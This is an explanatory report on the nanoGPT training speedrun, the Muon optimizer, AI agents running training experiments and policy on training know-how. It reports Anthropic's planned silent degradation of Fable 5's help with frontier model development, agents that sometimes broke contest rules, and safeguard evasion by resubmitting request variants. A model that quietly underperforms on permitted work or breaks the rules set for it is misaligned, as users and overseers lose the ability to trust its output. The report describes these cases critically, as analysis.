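Contestants may change almost anything about the network and the program, but not the text. Because training runs vary by chance, contestants must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% probability of getting such a result by luck. The organisers waive this requirement for entries that only make the program run faster. Under this waiver they accepted four records from mid-2025 that probably averaged 3.281. Jordan kept them on the list because he thought one of his earlier changes had caused the error.

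| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | llm.c baseline |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | a faster PyTorch feature for attention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | several changes to attention and to Muon |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | a variant of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | small improvements to many parts of the program |
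| by October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | eight-bit calculations, fewer layers and other changes |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Brunborg's table of repeated phrases |

Most of the early gain came from models learning more from each token. By October 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, about a fourteenth as much text, and took a nineteenth of the time. At nanochat's usual $24 an hour, the cost of an experiment at the record speed fell from $18 in May 2024 to 57 cents in March 2026, not counting several minutes to prepare the program before the first run.

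### Where the gains came from

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the contest in April 2026 as a possible way to measure how well AI agents do research. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time 31-fold. A METR researcher used Claude Code to sort the records by whether their ideas were imported straight from a paper or software library, adapted with significant changes, or invented in the contest.

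| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 times | switching to the Flash Attention 3 library |
| Adapted | 3.0 times | shortcuts between distant layers, borrowed from image networks |
| Invented | 1.6 times | Muon |

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 32 (6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6), which matches the total apart from rounding. Ideas from outside the contest therefore account for a 20-fold gain, and the contest's own inventions for much less. For example, the new attention feature used in the November 2024 record was sophisticated software, but the contestant mainly had to move the code over to it, which cut the time by 30%.

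Muon's first record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of 1.26 times. That leaves a speedup of about 1.27 times for all the other inventions combined, even though METR classified a third of the 57 records after the first 20 as inventions. The typical invention in those later records therefore cut the time by only one or two percent.

Contestants mostly combined published methods in one readable program. Several of these methods came from companies training much larger models. For example, contestants took soft-capping, a limit on how extreme the network's raw scores can get, from Google's Gemma 2. For most of the contest's history, methods have moved mainly from large models to small ones.

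The figures depend on one person's judgement, with help from an AI model, about what counts as an invention. METR also cautions that the history includes only ideas that worked. A laboratory would have to ask the contestants about their failed experiments to learn how many the contest had saved it from running.

### How Muon works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Adam, the usual optimizer, updates each number in a matrix separately, with a step that depends on how large that number's recent gradients have been. (A gradient is the slope of the loss, which determines which way the optimizer moves a parameter.) Muon instead computes an update for the matrix as a whole.

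Muon first adds the gradients for a matrix to a running total of the same shape, where older gradients count less and less. This standard technique, called momentum, smooths out random variation between batches of text.

The next part is what distinguishes Muon. Any matrix *M* can be written as

*M* = *U* *S* *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions and *S* contains a strength for each pair of directions. In a typical update, a few directions may be far stronger than the rest, so a step along *M* would change the layer mostly in those few ways. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal by replacing *M* with *U* *V*ᵀ, then moves the parameters by a small multiple of the result. The weaker directions, which may contain something useful but rare, now have about as much influence as the strong ones.

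Calculating *U*, *S* and *V* exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides the matrix by its overall size, so no strength is above 1, and then applies a short formula five times. The formula changes each strength *s* as follows:

*s* → 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

Suppose an update has three directions, with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1.

| Stage | Strong direction | Middle direction | Weak direction |
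|---|---|---|---|
| Original update | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After dividing by overall size | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| After one application | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| After two | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| After three | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| After four | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| After five | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strongest direction started out 100 times as strong as the weakest, and they end up roughly equal. A very small strength more than triples each time the formula is applied, so five applications are usually enough. The strengths end up between about 0.7 and 1.1 rather than at exactly 1, but the contestants found by experiment that this hardly matters. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which is what Nvidia's chips do best, so Muon adds less than 2% to the training time.

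Jordan and colleagues estimate that Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as Adam and needs less memory. The contest is a poor way to check this because its best time with Adam, about 31 minutes, comes from an old version of the network. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, Srivastava (2025) gave both optimizers a modern network and tuned the settings for each. Adam took 10 minutes and 15 seconds, while Muon took 6 minutes and 7 seconds, making it 1.7 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks still differed in a couple of details that he lacked the computing power to tune away. Still, updating the network and its settings cut Adam's time to a third, a bigger gain than switching to Muon.

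### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

According to METR, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai later adopted Muon for their large open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, over 400,000 times as much as the llm.c baseline that Muon helped to beat. This is the clearest known case of an idea from this family of teaching code being used to train a model near the frontier.

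If Muon saved the same factor of 1.5 at that scale, training Kimi K2 with Adam would have taken another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the price Magic paid for computing, that would have cost about $4 million. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't estimate how much either company saved.

The teaching code was only partly responsible for Muon. Jordan and colleagues worked out many of the optimizer's details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures used to test image recognition. The mathematical idea came from Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and Bernstein sent the group a draft of their paper. nanoGPT contributed indirectly, since the contest's program derives from part of llm.c, which derives from nanoGPT. The contest gave the group a small, well-understood language model on which to show that Muon worked, and a public record that others could check.

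The group could probably have shown this on other public code, though perhaps not as quickly or to as many people. In most machine learning papers, the researchers who propose a method also choose and tune the methods they compare it with. In the speedrun, rivals have an incentive to find better settings for the old method, and anyone can rerun the winner's code for less than a dollar. That kind of evidence would help a company decide which of hundreds of proposed optimizers to test.

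Jordan and colleagues also tested the contest's methods on a somewhat larger model. In October 2024 they scaled up the record program to 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the small model, and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Training cost $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The small model's training time had by then fallen by a factor of about 3.5, so most of the gain, but not all of it, carried over to the larger model.

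The contest's second track, which trains the 350-million-parameter GPT-2, has a similar result. The llm.c baseline took 5.8 hours. The first entry from the contest, in January 2025, scaled up the program for the small model and took 29.3 minutes, nearly 12 times faster. At the time, the small model was training 15 times faster than its own baseline.

nanochat, which took many of its improvements from the speedrun, is another test, because its GPT-2 run trains a model about ten times as large as the one in the contest. But Karpathy chose the improvements that worked, so this can't tell us what share of the contest's ideas would.

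These tests are encouraging up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but they are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger, which often have different designs. Many current models are mixtures of experts, for example, while the contest's model uses its whole network for every token. Jordan and colleagues concede that some of their methods probably won't scale. Their example, soft-capping, is an odd one because it came from a bigger model, but it shows how hard it is to predict which methods will scale.

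### Methods that pay off only in large models

The researchers Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill have each used the contest to estimate how fast training methods improve. METR reports that, by their estimates, the computing needed to reach a given quality has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year since 2019. Gundlach's figure of 1.6 is for a fixed model size and dataset. Over seven years it compounds to about 27, close to the contest's 31-fold gain.

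Those 31-fold gains took less than two years, a rate of about 6.5 times a year. Gundlach's estimate is much lower because it spreads the gain over the whole period since 2019. This is the better way to measure progress, because the contestants spent much of their first year adding methods that other people had discovered while llm.c's GPT-2 design stayed the same. Predictions of how fast frontier training will improve are likely to be far too optimistic if they are based on the contest's record times.

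Gundlach's rate excludes gains from better training data, because contestants can't change the data. He estimates that including them would raise the rate to about 2.2 times a year, but he considers this figure hard to interpret because little is known about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Nanochat's switch to ClimbMix showed that data can matter.

The contest also can't detect methods that help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of training methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 and found that the biggest gains came from methods that help more as models get larger. The main examples are the transformer, which replaced an older design that read text one word at a time, and DeepMind's Chinchilla ratio of training text to model size. Most of the other methods they tested saved about the same proportion of computing at every size.

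The following invented figures show why this matters. Each is the factor by which a method reduces the computing needed, so a figure below 1 means the method increases it.

| Method | 10^18 FLOP, about the speedrun's scale | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, close to Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit grows with size | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Same benefit at every size | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trick for small models | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

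A contestant who tried the method in the top row would see a slower run and discard it. The other two methods would both set records, and nobody could tell from the contest that one of them is useless to a large developer. To find out, a developer has to train models at several sizes and check whether the benefit grows or shrinks as the models get larger. One node is enough for the first few sizes, but a developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP will also want tests at 10^21 or 10^22, which cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars each.

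Some records are clearly tricks of this kind. One contestant found that the program ran faster with 64 settings of a certain type than with 56 or 72, apparently because of how eight chips divide the work. Another, from 2026, saved half a second by adjusting a limit to match the typical length of documents in FineWeb. A third improved the score by ruling out tokens that couldn't come next, but only while measuring the final loss. These are fair ways to win, but they are of little use to a developer with different chips and text.

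Gundlach sees no method in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with scale. METR thinks Muon is one, but gives no measurements. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because a method that saves a third of the computing at every scale is worth a lot to a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a run. But the lack of a clear example means the contest is unlikely to produce an advance comparable to the transformer.

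The contest also leaves out much of what makes large runs possible. Gundlach found that nearly all of its speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. These results are approximate because he relied on AI models to estimate the operations in each record. The llm.c baseline already used its chips efficiently, so contestants had little to gain from running operations faster. Because the contest is limited to one machine, they also had no reason to write the software that large clusters need.

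### Brunborg's table of repeated phrases

Brunborg's October 2026 run is the most extreme case of a gain that might not mean a better model. He cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional improvement than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's method looks up phrases that have occurred before. Earlier contestants had left the machine's CPUs mostly idle while the H100s did the training, and Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each short sequence of tokens, known as an n-gram, the table lists which tokens came next and how often. As the network processes a text, the program looks up the latest few tokens and gives the network the most common continuations as hints. The network learns during training how much weight to give them.

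Long matches are uncommon but reliable. Suppose the text so far is "If you prick us, do we not". The last few words are common and could continue in many ways, so a hint based on them is weak. The whole phrase is rare, but nearly everyone who wrote it was quoting Shakespeare, so a table that contains it will almost always give "bleed" as the next word.

This line is in the contest's validation text, along with passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation. Each occurs between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens, so the network itself has probably never trained on them. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, giving the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss falls to between 0.03 and 0.19, and the probability rises to between 83% and 97%. Famous passages show the effect clearly, but Brunborg found that most of the gain comes from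 ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The savings are so large because the contest averages the loss over all tokens. Imagine that reliable hints cover a fifth of the text and bring the loss there down to 0.2. The model can then have a loss of 4.05 on the rest and still meet the target:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 4.05 = 3.28

Brunborg doesn't use these exact proportions, but the principle is the same. At a loss of 4.05, a network assigns the right token a probability of about 1.7%, compared with 3.8% at 3.28. Reaching 4.05 takes much less training.

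The network and table together predict web text as well as the earlier record models, which is what the contest measures. But the network has probably become less capable in every other way, since it has trained for only a few seconds and can rely on the table for much of the prediction. The table's hints would help little with a math problem that nobody had written down before, or with a conversation about a user's own plans. Someone could test this by measuring the CORE scores of the earlier record model and of Brunborg's model with and without the table. The table might help with some CORE questions too, since many of them concern well-known facts.

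It would be wrong to dismiss the method as cheating, though, because language models have difficulty learning facts that they have seen only once or twice, and a table can store such facts easily. The record before Brunborg's already used a large table indexed by short sequences of tokens, and METR traces an earlier contestant's table partly to Engram, a design from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. A large developer that stored rare facts outside the network could perhaps use the network's parameters for something else. Whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model size is an open question. A bigger model remembers more by itself, so it would need the table less.

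Brunborg presents his run as the new world record, but it's unclear whether the organisers have accepted it. The contest's main rules, as of October 2025, don't mention lookup tables. They allow any change that doesn't alter the streams of training and validation tokens, as long as the result is still a valid probability model. Brunborg could argue that his run meets both conditions, but a critic could answer that a table of 37 billion tokens is a second source of data, with about 50 times as much text as the record run of October 2025 trained on. The organisers have excluded an entry on such grounds before. In January 2025 a contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, and the organisers listed the run as notable but outside the rules because it changed the tokens.

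OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest in which a submission has to fit into 16 megabytes, explicitly bars entries from using training data during evaluation unless the data fits within that limit, according to its FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* Brunborg's text would take up about 74 gigabytes at two bytes per token, over 4,000 times the limit. Both contests have sensible rules for what they measure, which is how quickly a machine can produce a good predictor in the speedrun and how much a small file can contain in Parameter Golf. The speedrun's record time has therefore become a poor guide to how fast anyone can train a good network, even if the organisers accept the run.

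### Who gains most from a published method

METR's breakdown allows a rough comparison between a newcomer and a large laboratory. A newcomer who knows only the llm.c baseline of 2024 and switches to the contest's program of March 2026 gets the full 31-fold speed-up on a model of that size. The laboratory presumably knew most of the imported and adapted methods already, because they came from published papers and widely used software. Only the inventions could be new to it, so its speed-up is at most 1.6-fold, and less if some of them fail on large models.

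Measured in money, large laboratories may gain more than newcomers. A method that cuts the cost of training by a third saves a hobbyist about $330 on a $1,000 run and a laboratory about $33 million on a $100 million run. The laboratory can also make better use of unproven ideas. If it has a thousand times the hardware, it can test every new record's method at several model sizes in a day and keep the few that work, whereas a newcomer mostly has to trust other people's reports. New methods that turn out to scale, such as Muon, are therefore worth far more to large developers, though newcomers gain more from everything else in the contest.

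Companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai fall between these two. They have large clusters but spend less than the leading American laboratories. They may gain the most, since they can test a method at scale and have a greater need to save computing. This would explain why the known users of Muon are companies of this kind, but it may also be because they publish more about their training. A closed laboratory could have been using Muon, or something better, without telling anyone.

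People also learn from the contest, which may matter more than the programs it produces. The hobbyist who summarised the 2025 records on a forum works outside AI and has no colleagues in the field. He wrote that regular feedback from timed runs had helped him learn a great deal, because he could see at once whether an idea was any good. He advised others to try many ideas quickly instead of looking for a perfect one, which is practical only when a run costs a dollar or less.

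Brunborg learned more formally. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who teaches CS336 at Stanford, noted that Brunborg had excelled in that course. A good course can evidently prepare someone to outdo a large group of experienced contestants. But one excellent student's success is weak evidence of how much the course helps others, and he might have done just as well after learning from nanoGPT or from papers. Either way, he needed skills that no minimal codebase requires, such as building a very large table in seconds on processors that everyone else had ignored.

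Methods found on small models may contribute to misuse mostly indirectly, through large models whose weights are released. Someone who wants a dangerous general-purpose model gains little from training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 1.43 minutes instead of 45. But Moonshot AI and Z.ai released the weights of the models they trained with Muon, so whatever those models gained from it is available to anyone who downloads them, including people who couldn't train a model at all.

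## Whether training know-how can still be withheld

Withholding training know-how used to mean not publishing it. That no longer works for the basics, which are in public code, courses and papers. Coding agents have become another source, because they can write and tune a training program for someone who couldn't do it alone. Companies can still limit what their agents help with, and governments can regulate training, exports or even research.

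### Agents that run the experiments

In 2025 agents were still poor at reproducing known improvements to training code. For *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues built 19 tasks from the nanoGPT speedrun. In each, the agent received one record-holder's program and had to reproduce the improvement behind the next record. Some agents also got a hint, such as an outline of the new code or a description like one in a research paper. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

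In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent runs the experiments. The agent edits one file of a small nanochat model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change only if the validation loss falls. It ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model and found about 20 improvements. Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. He had already tuned the program by hand, but the agent found things he had overlooked, including a missing scaling factor in the attention calculation.

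Running 700 five-minute experiments takes 58 hours and would cost about $1,400 on an 8×H100 node at $24 an hour. The improvements save about $5 per run, so a hobbyist would have to train about 265 models to recover the cost. The search makes sense only because one person can pay for it and publish the result for everyone.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger test by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing and trains open models. Two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on a track of the speedrun where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the entry with the fewest training steps wins. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the best human entry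 at the time.

The agents relied heavily on other people's published work. Working separately at first, they reached 3,100 and 3,296 steps. In the last session they reached 2,930 and 2,950, partly by using Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a contestant had posted publicly. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and the researchers restarted it, and it then checked the latest public entries. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

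The agents also needed some supervision. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or was spending too long on one method. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. They rarely tried removing earlier additions, some of which were making the result worse.

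Later models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on the same track. It measures how much of the gap between a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600 each model closed. For Claude Fable 5, which needed 2,726 steps, the calculation is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Days of work |
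|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12% | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5's lead is partly due to its longer run, since it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 after a day. But time alone doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and completed 963 experiments, more than Fable 5's 811, but closed less than half as much of the gap. No model matched the human record, which had fallen by 390 steps since May. The people who lowered it may have used agents too. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Fable 5.2, so agents can probably do better now.

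### Whether teaching code still matters

An agent that can improve a training program can also write one. Mirendil's agents wrote nearly all the code for a large training run, a much harder task than writing something like nanochat. So people who only want a working program now gain little from public teaching code.

People who want to understand or check a training program still benefit from educational codebases. Constantin checked every function that AI models wrote for him, which would be difficult for someone who had never read a working training program. AI agents also need a reliable starting point with a clear score. Autoresearch and Prime Intellect's tests both used programs derived from Karpathy's.

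The agents have almost certainly learned from this code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable 5's tests and safeguards, says the model's training data includes public information from the internet. By then nanoGPT had been public for more than three years, with thousands of copies and many tutorials. How much the code helped is unknown. To find out, a laboratory would have to train a capable model without this code or anything derived from it, then test the model as an agent. Small models are too weak to test as agents, so outsiders couldn't do the experiment cheaply.

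It is easier to see what agents read while they work. Prime Intellect's agents looked through public entries, earlier records and other people's copies of the code, and their results improved when they used recent human ideas. Public records therefore make agents more useful for training research, though this applies more to the speedrun, where new ideas keep appearing, than to a finished teaching program. If someone deleted nanochat today, agents would still have what they learned from it and plenty of similar code.

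In May 2026 Karpathy, who had explained his methods in public, joined Anthropic, where many methods are secret. His move may limit the spread of know-how, even though employees often spread it when they change companies. Others can continue nanochat because its licence lets anyone copy and change it, but they can't publish what he learns at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's limit on help with frontier models

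A company that provides a coding agent can restrict the knowledge it shares or applies. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The original system card disclosed that the model would be less effective at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, software for training across many machines, or AI chips. Users would not know when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the planned methods, which included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small changes to its parameters.

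Anthropic said it was concerned that it might speed up other developers who would build equally risky models without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most likely to break that rule, and a technical limit would apply to them too.

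There was also a reason to hide the safeguard. Some attackers get around safeguards by sending many versions of a request and keeping the ones the system doesn't flag. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that a visible refusal makes this easy, while a slightly worse answer is harder to detect. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation, saying that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner.

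The limit caused an immediate outcry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Some critics feared that academics could no longer test the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) gave the example of training a reranker for his own small travel company. Ordinary companies now train models, so their developers could get a bad answer and have no way to tell whether it came from a hidden restriction or a mistake.

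In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, asked why Anthropic had not sent these requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology and hacking. He saw the limit as a way to protect the company's lead and argued that a future with many open developers would be safer than one controlled by a single company. Anthropic's safety concern may be sincere, but the limit also helps it commercially, so outsiders have good reason to want independent checks on its scope.

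The hidden version would have been especially bad for safety research. If an agent quietly wrote worse code for one of the two models in a controlled comparison, the researcher might blame the treatment for the damage. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that hardly any of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. People also couldn't have reported false alarms they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have had less reason to correct them and less information to work from.

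Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, less than two days after the release. In its apology, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but made it visible, so that Claude would openly pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8, an earlier and weaker model. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop such refusals altogether.

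Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, a figure that Fortune (2026) also reported, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This sounds negligible, but it may be a large share of those organisations' work. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would affect

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the figure would be 3%. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to choose between these. The estimate is also for the hidden version, which was meant to be narrower, so the visible one probably affects more traffic.

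### The current limit and safety researchers

By October 2026, the limit's stated scope was fairly narrow. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives as examples software for training across many machines, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain unusual chips. Pretraining pipelines were listed in June but no longer are. These are only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic now allows all work on such pipelines. But the limit seems to be aimed at what large developers do, rather than at training a small model on one server.

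The limit on model development also extends beyond Fable. Anthropic lists frontier model development among the categories that can trigger a block on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It is less clear whether the limit applies to Fable 5.2, released in November. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. But the launch post for Fable 5 also left out the limit, which appeared only in the system card, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has removed it.

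Safeguards block some of O'Brien's requests, most likely those to analyze detailed records of how chips spend their time, but they have not interfered with starting and monitoring training runs. He is not yet sure how much he loses by falling back to Opus. His team hasn't tried switching to open-weight models, partly because Claude is so good and partly because they have built their own tools around it.

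The safeguards can also respond to text the user didn't write, because they check files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. A researcher's folder of training code might therefore cause a block during an unrelated task. A reader of the forum post on silent safeguards reported that their session fell back to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader found Opus's work so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

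Anthropic charges for requests in this category even when it blocks them before Claude answers, to discourage coordinated attempts to get around the safeguards. It explains that false alarms are less common in this category, biology and distillation than in its other categories. But a safety researcher whose request is blocked by mistake still pays for it, and may then pay again for the answer from Opus.

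The limit hinders a determined developer only to the extent that Fable is better than the best alternative. In Prime Intellect's comparison, Opus 4.8, the model that took over flagged requests in June, closed 39% of the gap, and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, closed 52%. Fable 5 did best despite the limit, which suggests that the safeguards don't stop people from improving the training of small models. The comparison didn't measure how well the models help with large clusters, the limit's main target, and the difference may be larger there. But open-weight models keep improving, so Anthropic can probably delay this kind of help by months rather than prevent it.

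### Computing thresholds in law

Laws on AI development mostly apply above a certain amount of training computation. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is "general-purpose". The developer of such a model has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

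California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish information about these models before releasing them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The first nanochat run used about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP and Vergnes's $998 model about 1.5 × 10^21, both far below all three thresholds. The last column uses Vergnes's compute price in the first row and Magic's in the other two.

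| Threshold | Compared with the first nanochat | Compared with Vergnes's model | Approximate cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 FLOP | 2,600 times | 67 times | $67,000 |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | 260,000 times | 6,700 times | $25 million |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 million times | 67,000 times | $250 million |

A university group could reach the lowest threshold, but the consequences would be mild. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation if the model poses no systemic risk. Those developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Neither law restricts who may read or publish training code, or forbids training a model of any size.

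Training know-how can weaken these thresholds over time. Over five years, Gundlach's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency each year compounds to

1.6^5 ≈ 10.5

so a run of 10^25 FLOP would then produce roughly what takes 10^26 today, while still falling below California's threshold. Lawmakers can lower a threshold to make up for this, but they would then cover more small developers, including researchers.

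The thresholds also miss small specialised models. AlphaFold's training compute, 10^20 FLOP, is a thousandth of the lowest threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that would not have covered a model of AlphaFold's size either. For such models, a rule based on the data or the intended use would make more sense than one based on compute.

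### How US export rules treat published software

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, but its main rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, the Export Administration Regulations, generally don't apply to published software and technology. Software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. Training software such as nanochat can therefore qualify, and nanochat does. The few exceptions are mainly for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make firearms.

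Teaching and research have similar exemptions. A university can generally teach a course in its catalogue to foreign students without an export licence, even if the material would need one elsewhere, so Stanford can teach CS336 to students from any country. Research that scientists intend to publish is also mostly exempt. These exemptions don't cover a company's secret training methods. If the government put them on its control list, an engineer might need a licence to explain them to a foreign colleague, even in the same office.

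The US government came close to controlling weights in this way. In January 2025, it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Even this rule, US policy at its strictest, exempted published weights and did not restrict open training code. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply.

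A hosted model is much easier to control. On 12 June 2026, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access for foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had reported a method of getting around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard against the method.

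The order shows that a government can cut off a hosted coding agent within a day, though it had nothing to do with training know-how. A government couldn't do the same to nanochat or to an open-weight agent running on a user's own machine. Few people depended on Fable 5 three days after its release, but a similar order now would interrupt a lot of research. Safety researchers outside the United States would have the most to fear from it.

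Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for published software, but the courts might object. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A licence requirement for teaching code would face the same challenge, and the code would already be abroad before the requirement took effect.

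### MIRI's proposal to restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, published a draft treaty in November 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts research that could make those limits ineffective.

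The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also requires countries to register and monitor groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The first nanochat and Vergnes's model are well below both training limits, but the eight B200s Vergnes rented would need monitoring. Each is rated at about 2.25 times the speed of an H100, so together they equal about 18 H100s. A node with eight H100s would be below the chip limit.

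The research restrictions follow from the limit on training. In effect, what a run can achieve depends on

computing × efficiency of the method

If training methods became 100 times as efficient, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that now takes 10^26. Magic's fiftyfold saving on predicting code makes a gain of this size at least conceivable. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training. It would also restrict research on training with consumer hardware or scattered machines, because people could use such methods where inspectors can't see them.

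A student could presumably still train a model with nanochat under this treaty. But the nanochat leaderboard, the speedrun, autoresearch and Prime Intellect's experiments are all attempts to make training faster, which is the kind of work the draft is meant to stop. MIRI's proposal is therefore the clearest example of a policy that would treat the public efforts around these codebases as a danger, even though it is concerned with superintelligence rather than hobbyists' models.

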